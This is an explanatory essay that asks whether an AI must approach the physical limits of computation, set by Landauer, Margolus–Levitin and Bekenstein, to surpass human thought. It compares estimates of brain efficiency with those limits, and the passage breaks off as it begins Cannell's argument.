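# Does an AI need to approach the physical limits of computing to outthink humans?

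## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The physical limits of computing are the bounds that the laws of nature place on how much a brain or machine can compute with a given amount of energy, matter, space or time. No signal travels faster than light, a region of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat (the Landauer limit). The *physical ceiling* is the most computing that such laws allow. It comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because people want to know how far a machine could surpass human thought, and whether it would have to approach the ceiling to do so.

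Two other limits lie below the physical ceiling. The *conventional ceiling* applies to computers that erase information as they work, as today's chips and the brain both do. The *engineering limit* is the best that a known or foreseeable technology could reach, and it may be far below the physical ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, acknowledges that practical systems may remain well below the fundamental limits.

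### Two claims and one scale

The dispute is between two claims:

- (a) An AI must come near the physical ceiling to outthink people.
- (b) An AI only has to be significantly closer to the ceiling than people are.

To outthink people, here, is to reach better predictions, plans or designs than they do on the same problem in the time available.

The usual definitions of superintelligence fit claim (b) more naturally, because they measure it against human performance. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated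 experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also finish perhaps ten times sooner. This standard is still below the theoretical maximum, which they represent with AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer could run.

A definition can't refute claim (a), though, because the ceiling might lie just above human performance. In that case, only a machine near the ceiling could outthink humans.

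A little algebra shows when each claim holds. Let *H* be the human level on some scale, *A* the AI's level and *C* the ceiling. Let *g* be the lead, as a ratio, that an AI needs in order to outthink people, and say that anything within a factor *n* of the ceiling counts as near it. Then:

- the AI has the lead it needs when *A* ≥ *gH*;
- the AI is near the ceiling when *A* ≥ *C*/*n*.

If *C*/*H* is greater than *gn*, being near the ceiling is sufficient for having the lead but not necessary. Every machine near the ceiling has the lead, but so do machines between *gH* and *C*/*n*, which are not near the ceiling.

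Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling is a million times the human level, that an AI needs a hundredfold lead, and that "near" means within a factor of ten. An AI with exactly that lead operates at one ten-thousandth of the ceiling, so claim (b) is right. If the ceiling is only 500 times the human level, the same lead puts the AI within a factor of five of the ceiling, and claim (a) is right. If the ceiling is 50 times the human level, no AI can get the lead it needs. Which claim is right therefore depends on how far the ceiling is above the human level and how large a lead the AI needs, and the existence of a ceiling doesn't determine either.

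In *Superintelligent* (2016), a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks machine performance in a domain from subhuman through par-human, weakly superhuman and strongly superhuman to optimal. He calls a machine superintelligent if it is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because no machine can be strongly superhuman at games like tic-tac-toe, which a competent person already plays perfectly. In such games *C* equals *H*, and an optimal machine has no advantage over such a person.

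MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) recounts that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Nobody has worked out perfect play on the full Go board, so nobody can say how far the programs fall short of it, but they didn't need to play perfectly to beat the best humans.

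*H*, *A* and *C* can stand for computing power or for results on a task, and the answer may depend on which. A thousandfold lead in computing power might produce an overwhelming lead on one kind of problem and a lead of only a few per cent on another.

### Three units

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. A single-storey house is about 3 metres high and the Eiffel Tower a little over 300, so the tower is two orders of magnitude taller. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

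A *FLOP* (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as adding €2.50 to €1.75. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a computer's speed, and FLOP/J, the number per joule of energy, measures its energy efficiency. A person who did one such addition every second would need about 32 million years to match one second of a machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing would match the brain, used FLOP/s to measure both brains and computers. The unit is convenient for comparing the two, but it leaves out the movement of data between memory and processor, which often limits a computer more than the arithmetic does.

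*Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A method that halves the computing needed for a result counts as doubling the computer's power. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute for AI over roughly the past decade by multiplying three yearly factors: about 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain. The spending factor differs from the other two because buying more chips doesn't bring any single chip closer to physical limits.

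### Five ways of being closer

"Closer to the ceiling" is ambiguous until someone says what the scale measures. There are at least five candidates.

| Measure | Typical unit | What a lead on it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | FLOP/J | More computing from the same power supply |
| Speed of each step | Steps per second | Earlier answers where each step depends on the one before |
| Density | FLOP/s or bits per litre | A smaller machine with shorter distances for signals to cross |
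| Total amount of computing | FLOP/s, over all the hardware in use | Larger models, longer searches, more copies at work |
| Quality of algorithms | FLOP needed to reach a given result | Better results from the same hardware |

An AI can lead on some of these and trail on others. MIRI, which thinks machines will far surpass people, states that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, but grants that computer hardware is currently far less energy efficient than the brain. Density is harder to compare at a glance because the brain fills a volume with its circuits, while chips mostly spread theirs over flat surfaces.

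A computer can use energy less efficiently than a brain and still do more computing in total, if it draws enough power. Take a hypothetical data centre that draws a gigawatt and gets one hundredth as much computing from each joule as a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the data centre has 50 million times the power and does the computing of 500,000 brains, even though it is further than a brain from the physical limit on energy per operation. All living people together, some eight billion, still have about 16,000 times as much computing as the data centre. Anyone making a claim about "human hardware" therefore has to specify whether they mean one brain or all of them.

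The total also has no fixed limit, unlike the energy an operation needs. Physics limits how much a given supply of matter and energy can compute, but a builder can always look for a larger supply. What the extra computing achieves is a separate question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the recent economic models in which AI speeds up its own development mostly track its computational efficiency, and so the amount of AI labour available. Ord would call the result a labour explosion, because nothing in such a model makes any single AI more intelligent. A large workforce may outthink a small one if the problem can be split up.

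Algorithm quality is the hardest of the five to measure. It also qualifies the logic above, because hardware near the physical limits is sufficient only if the algorithms are good enough to use it. A computer at those limits running a bad program would not outthink humans. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about the abacus, the slide rule and the calculator, which compute faster and more accurately than people but which no one considers more intelligent.

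### Where the dispute comes from

The best-known short argument on the subject is in Yudkowsky's wiki entry, where he says that "bounded" does not imply "small". He grants that a superintelligence is "still bounded", meaning that it is not infinitely smart or fast, doesn't know everything, and can't bring about every outcome that one could describe. He compares it to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot either but would still burn someone wearing a standard flame-retardant suit.

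The supernova comparison shows that the existence of a limit doesn't make whatever is under it safe, but it doesn't show that the limit is high. A supernova's temperature has been measured, whereas people disagree about the corresponding numbers for superintelligence. Ord makes a similar point about growth. He thinks something will probably stop an explosive process in the physical world, but if the process levels off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the explosive model might still fit a very large range of capabilities.

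Yudkowsky's argument relies little on the physical limits of computing. He requires a superintelligence to be efficient relative to people, meaning that no human should be able to spot a predictable error in its estimates or find a better plan than the one it follows. His example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The machine may get the number wrong, but a person shouldn't be able to tell whether it is too high or too low.

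An earlier text supplied the list of ways in which a machine might get ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at MIRI's predecessor, argued in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) that the human level is no natural plateau. In his view it is an accident of evolution, set by such things as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. He named five advantages open to machines:

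- **Speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and a machine can pass them about four million times faster.
- **Serial depth.** The brain can't rapidly perform a computation of more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it relies on doing many things in parallel. A machine can do both.
- **Computational resources.** Skull size and metabolism limit the brain, while an AI could fill a building or a city.
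- **Rationality.** People form beliefs and pursue goals in ways far from the optimum, and designers could build machines to approximate it.
- **Introspective access and editability.** People can barely inspect or rewrite their own mental procedures. Programs can modify theirs.

The first two items concern speed, the third the total amount of computing, and the last two the quality of algorithms. The list omits energy per operation, the measure on which the brain compares best with computers. Muehlhauser gives little weight to density because, he writes, builders can add more circuits when circuits can get no smaller. The rationality item fits today's AI least well. He expected engineers to design agents from the ground up around optimal Bayesian reasoning, but today's leading systems are neural networks trained largely on human text, which doesn't guarantee such reasoning. None of the five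 items requires a machine near the physical limits of computing, although he describes the human level as a minor stop on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they hold that human brains are not near the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near them. They add that a strong lead on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other societies without better brains. So they don't think the danger depends on machines getting near the physical limits.

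Their worked example concerns speed. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Even if a machine had to run a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person, completing a year of thought in under an hour. The example covers only how many steps must run in a row, not how many transistors the job would take, how much power they would draw, or what program they should run.

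### The thought that people are already near a ceiling

Few people defend claim (a) explicitly. It usually appears as an objection that if people are already close to the best possible, a machine would have to get even closer to outthink them, and would gain little by doing so. One form of the objection is about hardware and the other is about tasks.

The hardware form of the claim is that the brain is already about as good a computer as physics or engineering permits. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, thinks Yudkowsky's forecast depends on "enormous room" for better hardware and software, and he disputes that this room exists. A forum post, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, predicts that limits will set in once AI reaches the human level of knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude, largely because progress in chips is slowing. That would be an engineering limit, and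 it could hold even if the physical limit were much higher. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports the idea that physics may keep the human brain from evolving into a much more powerful one. An elephant's brain is five million times larger than a honeybee's, and signals take over a hundred times as long to cross it. But a machine that isn't built from neurons need not share this constraint.

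The task form does not concern hardware. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe two ways a task can leave little headroom above human performance. It may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even unlimited intelligence does badly at it. A *task ceiling* is the best that any reasoner could do on a task with the information available. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording states the general idea in *Intelligence saturation*: "Intelligence is powerful. But it saturates." Heninger and Johnson think that many tasks still have ample headroom.

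Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues on his site The Technium that intelligence is not a single dimension, which would make "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, and that its dimensions are not infinite. The supernova comparison addresses the second point. The first is more serious, because the algebra above does put people, machines and the ceiling on one scale. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is not one number, but reply that animal intelligence isn't either, and people are still plainly ahead of chimpanzees. Their reply shows that a broad lead can exist without a single scale, but not how large a lead machines could get. That has to be worked out for each measure and task.

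The hardware form of the objection can fail while the task form still holds. If brains turned out to be a million times short of the physical ceiling, the hardware objection would fail, but some tasks could still be beyond a faster computer. Weather simulations, as Heninger and Johnson note, do worse after about ten days than a guess from historical averages, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, and a faster computer doesn't make those measurements more exact.

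## The physical limits on computing

Landauer's limit applies to the heat a computer gives off, the Margolus–Levitin bound applies to its speed, and the Bekenstein bound applies to its memory. The speed of light limits how quickly its parts can work together.

### Heat from erased bits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

*Q* = *kT* ln 2

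Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the result is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

Erasing a bit releases heat because the basic laws of physics are reversible. Anyone who knew the exact state of a closed system could, in principle, work out all its earlier states, so two different states can never turn into the same one. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the information about its earlier value has to go somewhere else. It moves into the surroundings as disorder in the motion of their atoms, as the engineer Michael Frank explains in *Back to the Future* (2018). A bit with two equally likely values carries an entropy of *k* ln 2, so the surroundings gain at least that much entropy. Multiplying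 it by their temperature gives the minimum heat released.

Ordinary arithmetic loses information too. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4. Nobody can tell from the 4 whether the computer added 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because its output reveals its input. Landauer's limit of *kT* ln 2 applies only to operations that lose information. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) recounts that this corrected John von Neumann's speculation in the 1950s that the limit applied to every logical operation.

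Cooling a computer lowers the limit, which is proportional to temperature, but on Earth the work needed for refrigeration cancels the gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, to a room at 300 kelvin. In September 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published an estimate that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor could serve as a memory bit at about five times Landauer's limit for 4.2 kelvin. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the estimate leaves out refrigeration and relies on simulations, because the team measured a steadily rocking whirlpool and not an erasure. One of the paper's three referees opposed the final version.

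### From erasures to FLOP per joule

Landauer's limit counts erased bits, so comparing it with a real computer requires an estimate of how many bits a useful operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, made a rough one. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. They allowed a little more for intermediate steps and rounded to 10:

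3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J

The answer moves in inverse proportion to the number of erasures.

| Erasures per FLOP | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Where such a number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | The same count for 4-bit numbers |
| 10 | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Davidson and colleagues' count for 8-bit numbers |
| 40 | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | The same count for 32-bit numbers |
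| 300 | 10<sup>18</sup> | An 8-bit multiplier in which every logic gate erases one bit |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | A hypothetical machine that also erases many bits in memory and control circuits |

The figure of 10 in the fourth row assumes that a circuit can get rid of nearly all its intermediate results without erasing them, which ordinary logic gates can't do. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers has about 300 gates, and in an ordinary chip each gate overwrites its old output when the next calculation arrives. For a machine built entirely of ordinary gates, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/J is a more realistic ceiling. This is 30 times lower than the ceiling given by Davidson and colleagues. That difference is small beside the gap of more than six orders of magnitude they find between today's chips and their ceiling, but it would matter a good deal for a device only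 a hundred times short of that ceiling.

### Energy and speed

Landauer's limit applies to each erasure and puts no cap on how many a computer performs per second. That cap comes from quantum mechanics. To carry out a logical operation, a physical system has to change from one state into another that is clearly distinguishable from it. A quantum state changes because its components at different energies oscillate at different rates, and with little energy available, the oscillations are slow. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds for such a change, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>-34</sup> joule seconds. So:

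operations per second ≤ 2*E*/π*ħ*

The limit is about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second for each joule. *E* is the energy the computer contains, not the energy it uses up. The same joule can drive one operation after another, so the limit is compatible with a computer that gives off no heat. Lloyd notes that spreading the energy over more gates doesn't increase the total rate, because each gate then runs proportionally slower.

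*Bremermann's limit* is an older version of the same idea. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann estimated that a system with energy *E* can change state at most *E*/*h* times per second, where *h* is Planck's constant, or 2π*ħ*. If all the energy comes from mass, through *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, this gives 1.36 × 10<sup>50</sup> changes per second per kilogram, as Hannah Earley (2020) calculates in *Engines of Parsimony*. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The later theorem rests on a sounder argument, but the limit it gives is only four times higher.

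Cryptographers can use such figures to decide how long a secret key must be. A computer with the mass of the Earth that ran at Bremermann's limit and needed one operation per guess could try every 256-bit key in a little over two minutes, but it would need more than 10<sup>71</sup> years to try every 512-bit key.

### Information in a volume

The *Bekenstein bound*, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the information that a region of radius *R* with energy *E* can hold:

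bits ≤ 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

Bekenstein derived the bound from the physics of black holes, which have an entropy proportional to their surface area. If an object could hold more information than the bound allows, then dropping it into a black hole would destroy more entropy than the hole gained. Total entropy would then fall, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

Under this bound, one kilogram of matter in a litre could hold at most about 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and it is very loose at ordinary densities. Lloyd used thermodynamics to calculate a tighter estimate of about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits for the same mass and volume.

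### The speed of light and the size of a mind

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, the time a one-gigahertz processor takes for one step. A signal therefore needs at least a thousand steps to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, and about 42 million to cross the diameter of the Earth. This delay limits how often distant parts of a large machine can use each other's results, but not the total amount of computing the machine can do. It matters most when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

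Lloyd measures how parallel a computer's operation is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the computer by the time of one operation. When the ratio is high, the parts have to perform many operations on their own between signals from across the machine. A nerve signal at 75 metres per second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in two milliseconds, and light covers 600 kilometres in that time. A machine 600 kilometres across could thus send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. But if those parts worked a million times faster than neurons, the machine would have to shrink to 60 centimetres to keep the same ratio. A bigger one would behave less like a single fast mind and more like a group of fast minds whose communication is slow relative to their thinking.

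### The one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these bounds to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules and could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second on its 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Each bit could flip about 10<sup>19</sup> times per second, so it could flip billions of times while a signal crossed the machine.

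Compressing the computer would shorten the distances signals travel. At the extreme, it would become a black hole with a radius of about 10<sup>-27</sup> metres, which could perform as many operations per second, but on only 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. A signal would take about as long to go round the hole as a bit takes to flip. The hole would evaporate after some 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds, and Lloyd leaves open whether anyone could program one even in principle.

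Nobody expects to build the ultimate laptop. It would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Computing with this plasma would also require controlling it very precisely. To correct errors, the machine would have to get rid of the wrong bits, which it could only send out through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun radiates.

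He also considers a less extreme version made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus and about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per bit per second. It would perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second, but if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit would require it to give off about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A computer that erases information will therefore reach the heat limit long before it approaches the quantum limit on speed.

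### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to lost information, so a computer that loses none isn't subject to it. Landauer saw this but thought it had no practical use, because a machine that never erased anything would have to record every step, and the records would soon fill its memory.

In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed how a computer can clear its intermediate results without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forward, keeping all the intermediate results, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backward, which turns the intermediate results back into blank memory. Only the original input and the answer remain.

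The *Toffoli gate* is an example of a single step that works this way. It takes in three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as 1 exactly when the first two are both 1, like the output of an ordinary AND gate. But the first two bits come through unchanged, and a second pass through the gate restores the third. Toffoli gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

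Bennett's method needs extra time or memory. Running everything backward doubles the length of the calculation, although he showed in 1989 that a little extra memory can make the overhead much smaller. Reversible circuits also need additional lines for the bits they carry along. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, treats these additions as a drawback to weigh against the energy saved in each design. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) also predicts that a converted chip will take up more area.

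Reversible logic also saves little energy if the circuit itself is wasteful. An ordinary chip switches its voltages abruptly, and the energy stored in each signal becomes heat. An *adiabatic* circuit changes the voltages gradually and recovers most of that energy. The slower the change, the less it loses. Earley, who later co-founded the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the power to a quarter. Each chip then does half as many operations, using half the energy for each. Two such chips do as much work as the original in the same time with half the electricity, and by the same rule a hundred chips at a hundredth of the speed would need a hundredth of it. However, the buyer has to pay for a hundred chips, and the work has to be divisible among them.

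Earley derives what this means for large computers. Heat leaves only through the surface, so an ordinary machine's computing rate grows with its surface area *A*, however much hardware it has inside. In a reversible machine of volume *V*, the heat from each operation is proportional to the speed *f* of the parts, so total heat is proportional to *Vf*<sup>2</sup>. The surface can only remove heat in proportion to *A*, so the maximum speed is proportional to √(*A*/*V*) and the maximum computing rate to √(*AV*). If both machines become a hundred times larger in each dimension, the ordinary one computes 10,000 times faster and the reversible one 100,000 times faster.

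Frank knows of no valid argument from fundamental physics against improving such a machine's efficiency indefinitely. Earley thinks that completely heat-free computing is all but impossible, although engineers could in principle get as close to it as they liked by running the machine more slowly. The two views are compatible, because neither Frank nor Earley claims that a fast machine can be free of heat. A heat-free machine would also be delicate. Bennett calculated that in one made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the errors would mean erasing bits, which would release *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit.

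The hardware is far behind the theory. Frank and others at MIT designed fully reversible processors in the 1990s, but conventional chips were improving so fast that funders saw no need for them. In August 2025 Vaire, where Frank now works, tested a chip named Ice River, which used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The company's simulations had suggested savings of 50 per cent, as Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. In May 2025 Vaire also told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that it could halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody outside the company had yet verified that claim.

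Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but that it had a challenge ahead. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described a promising component that further demonstrators would have to follow. Vaire says it believes all computing will be reversible in 15 years, but it has a commercial interest in that prediction. A saving of 30 per cent is about 0.15 of an order of magnitude. It doesn't show that anyone can compute below Landauer's limit, because conventional chips use so much more energy than the limit that the new chip is still far above it.

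### The price of speed and reliability

Landauer's figure is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit perfectly, which would take infinitely long. Earley estimates that conventional computers use around 10<sup>8</sup> times this minimum per bit to run quickly and reliably.

A switch needs an energy barrier to keep thermal noise from flipping it. The chance that noise pushes it over a barrier of height *B* is about e<sup>-*B*/*kT*</sup>. A failure rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> takes a barrier of about 35 *kT*, which is 50 times Landauer's limit. Making the switch ten billion times more reliable raises that only to 83 times. Conventional circuits turn this energy into heat whenever they overwrite the bit, so a barrier 50 times Landauer's limit would lower their ceiling from 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J to 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A circuit that recovers its signal energy could avoid most of this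 loss.

Physicists use *stochastic thermodynamics*, a theory of small systems far from equilibrium, to study how speed affects the energy a computation needs. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute has done much to apply it to computers, including in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023). In 2018, Naoto Shiraishi, Ken Funo and Keiji Saito used the theory to prove a speed limit. For a given change of state and a given level of activity in the system, the minimum extra entropy is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so making the change twice as fast doubles that minimum.

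Some energy would still be wasted even if time were unlimited. A physical process wastes the least energy for one mix of inputs, and any other mix produces additional entropy, which Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky named the *mismatch cost*. For example, suppose an eraser wastes no energy on bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, but is given bits that are 0 nine times out of ten. Each of these bits carries only 0.47 bits of information, so Landauer's minimum for erasing it is 0.47 *kT* ln 2. The eraser still gives off the full *kT* ln 2, and the other 0.53 *kT* ln 2 is mismatch cost.

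Real computers can hardly avoid mismatch cost. A processor runs the same circuits through the same cycle again and again while the statistics of the data keep changing, so the circuits can't suit all the data equally well. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) describes a further energy loss from building a machine out of separate modules. Calculating the full mismatch cost takes detailed knowledge of the hardware, but *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) uses a method that gives a lower bound from the steps of the computation alone. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) extends such bounds to an algorithm that works on continuous variables. These losses add to Landauer's minimum, which makes 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J harder to reach, but the bounds don't yet provide a better figure.

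### Three meanings of "near the limit"

| Limit | What sets it | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling | Quantum mechanics, relativity and thermodynamics | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second per kilogram; no known maximum per joule |
| Conventional ceiling | Landauer's limit, for machines that erase bits | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J, or about 10<sup>18</sup> if every gate erases a bit |
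| Engineering limit | The best known or foreseeable technology | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J for chips of the present kind |

The last value comes from Davidson and colleagues, who start from about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J today and cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the current type of chip could improve about 200-fold. Unlike the two ceilings, this engineering limit can rise with new inventions, but researchers disagree about how far. Davidson and colleagues allow for new technology that approaches Landauer's limit, about four orders of magnitude higher. Frank expects any new technology that still erases bits to beat the last generation of silicon chips by only a modest factor, so that only reversible computing could go much further. He has spent his career on reversible computing and has a stake in the answer. But the energy needed for reliable operation partly supports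 his view, since it takes up nearly two of the four orders of magnitude unless the machine recovers its signal energy.

A chip that reached 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J would be within a factor of two of the engineering limit but 30,000 times below the conventional ceiling. A one-kilogram machine that ran at the conventional ceiling on a kilowatt of power would do 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. Even if each FLOP took a thousand elementary operations, that machine would be 25 orders of magnitude slower than Lloyd's ultimate laptop.

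## How close the human brain is to those limits

Comparing the brain with the physical limits requires knowing how much power it uses and how much computing it does. It uses about 20 watts. Its computing is much harder to measure because neurons don't perform FLOPs that can be counted, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does.

### How much computing would match a brain

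Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of answering:

- The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. If 10<sup>14</sup> synapses (the junctions between neurons) each receive one signal a second, and a computer needs ten FLOP to model each signal, the total is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.
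- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method combines the brain's energy budget with Landauer's limit.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain as evidence of how much computing goes on there. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

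He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggests that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent. He is a philosopher by training, and he describes these numbers as back-of-the-envelope estimates in a field that has no consensus.

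The limit method uses the brain's power consumption to estimate how much computing power would match it. At body temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules (Landauer's minimum), so a 20-watt brain can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match it. This figure is only an upper bound, because a brain that used a million times Landauer's minimum for each erasure would erase a millionth as many bits on the same 20 watts. The method can't be used to measure the brain's efficiency, because it assumes that the brain is perfectly efficient.

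Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he found that various experts, though not all, were quite confident in such arguments. The physicist Jess Riedel gave him detailed help with it. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, told him that the bound was reasonable but that the true figure was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. Carlsmith also consulted David Wolpert, whose work on mismatch cost suggests a lower figure too, because any energy the brain wastes leaves less of its 20 watts for erasures.

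Dividing Carlsmith's central figure by 20 watts gives 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J. The conventional ceiling, at 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J, is 600,000 times higher.

| Computing needed to match a brain (FLOP/s) | Efficiency at 20 watts (FLOP/J) | Distance below 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J | Distance below 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/J (every gate erases a bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 60 million times | 2 million times |
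| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 600,000 times | 20,000 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6,000 times | 200 times |

The brain's efficiency is more uncertain than the ceiling, but every row places the brain at least a couple of orders of magnitude below that ceiling. Davidson and colleagues put the engineering limit for chips of the present kind at 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J, which is only 40 times better than the central estimate for the brain and slightly worse than the highest estimate.

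### Yudkowsky's half a million

Yudkowsky claimed nearly the same gap in a 2021 passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He put the brain at roughly 500,000 times less efficient than "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature".

His reason was how neurons signal. A neuron at rest keeps different concentrations of charged atoms (ions) on the two sides of its membrane. To send a spike, it opens channels that let some of them flow through. Before that stretch of fibre can fire again, molecular pumps have to push thousands of ions back, and each push uses chemical energy.

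Yudkowsky contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel for those pumps. It may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but it has been evolving for more than 1.5 billion years and nearly everything a cell does depends on it. Neurons evolved later, and the biological "software" for general intelligence much later still, so he expected that software to be less than 1 per cent efficient too.

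The passage contains no calculation, so its agreement with the 600,000 above may be partly luck. Pumping thousands of ions uses far more energy than erasing one bit, but whether it is wasteful depends on how much computing the ions do.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks the physical limits of computing matter a great deal. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates the least energy a brain-like computer could use by adding up the energy needed for its bits, wires and synapses.

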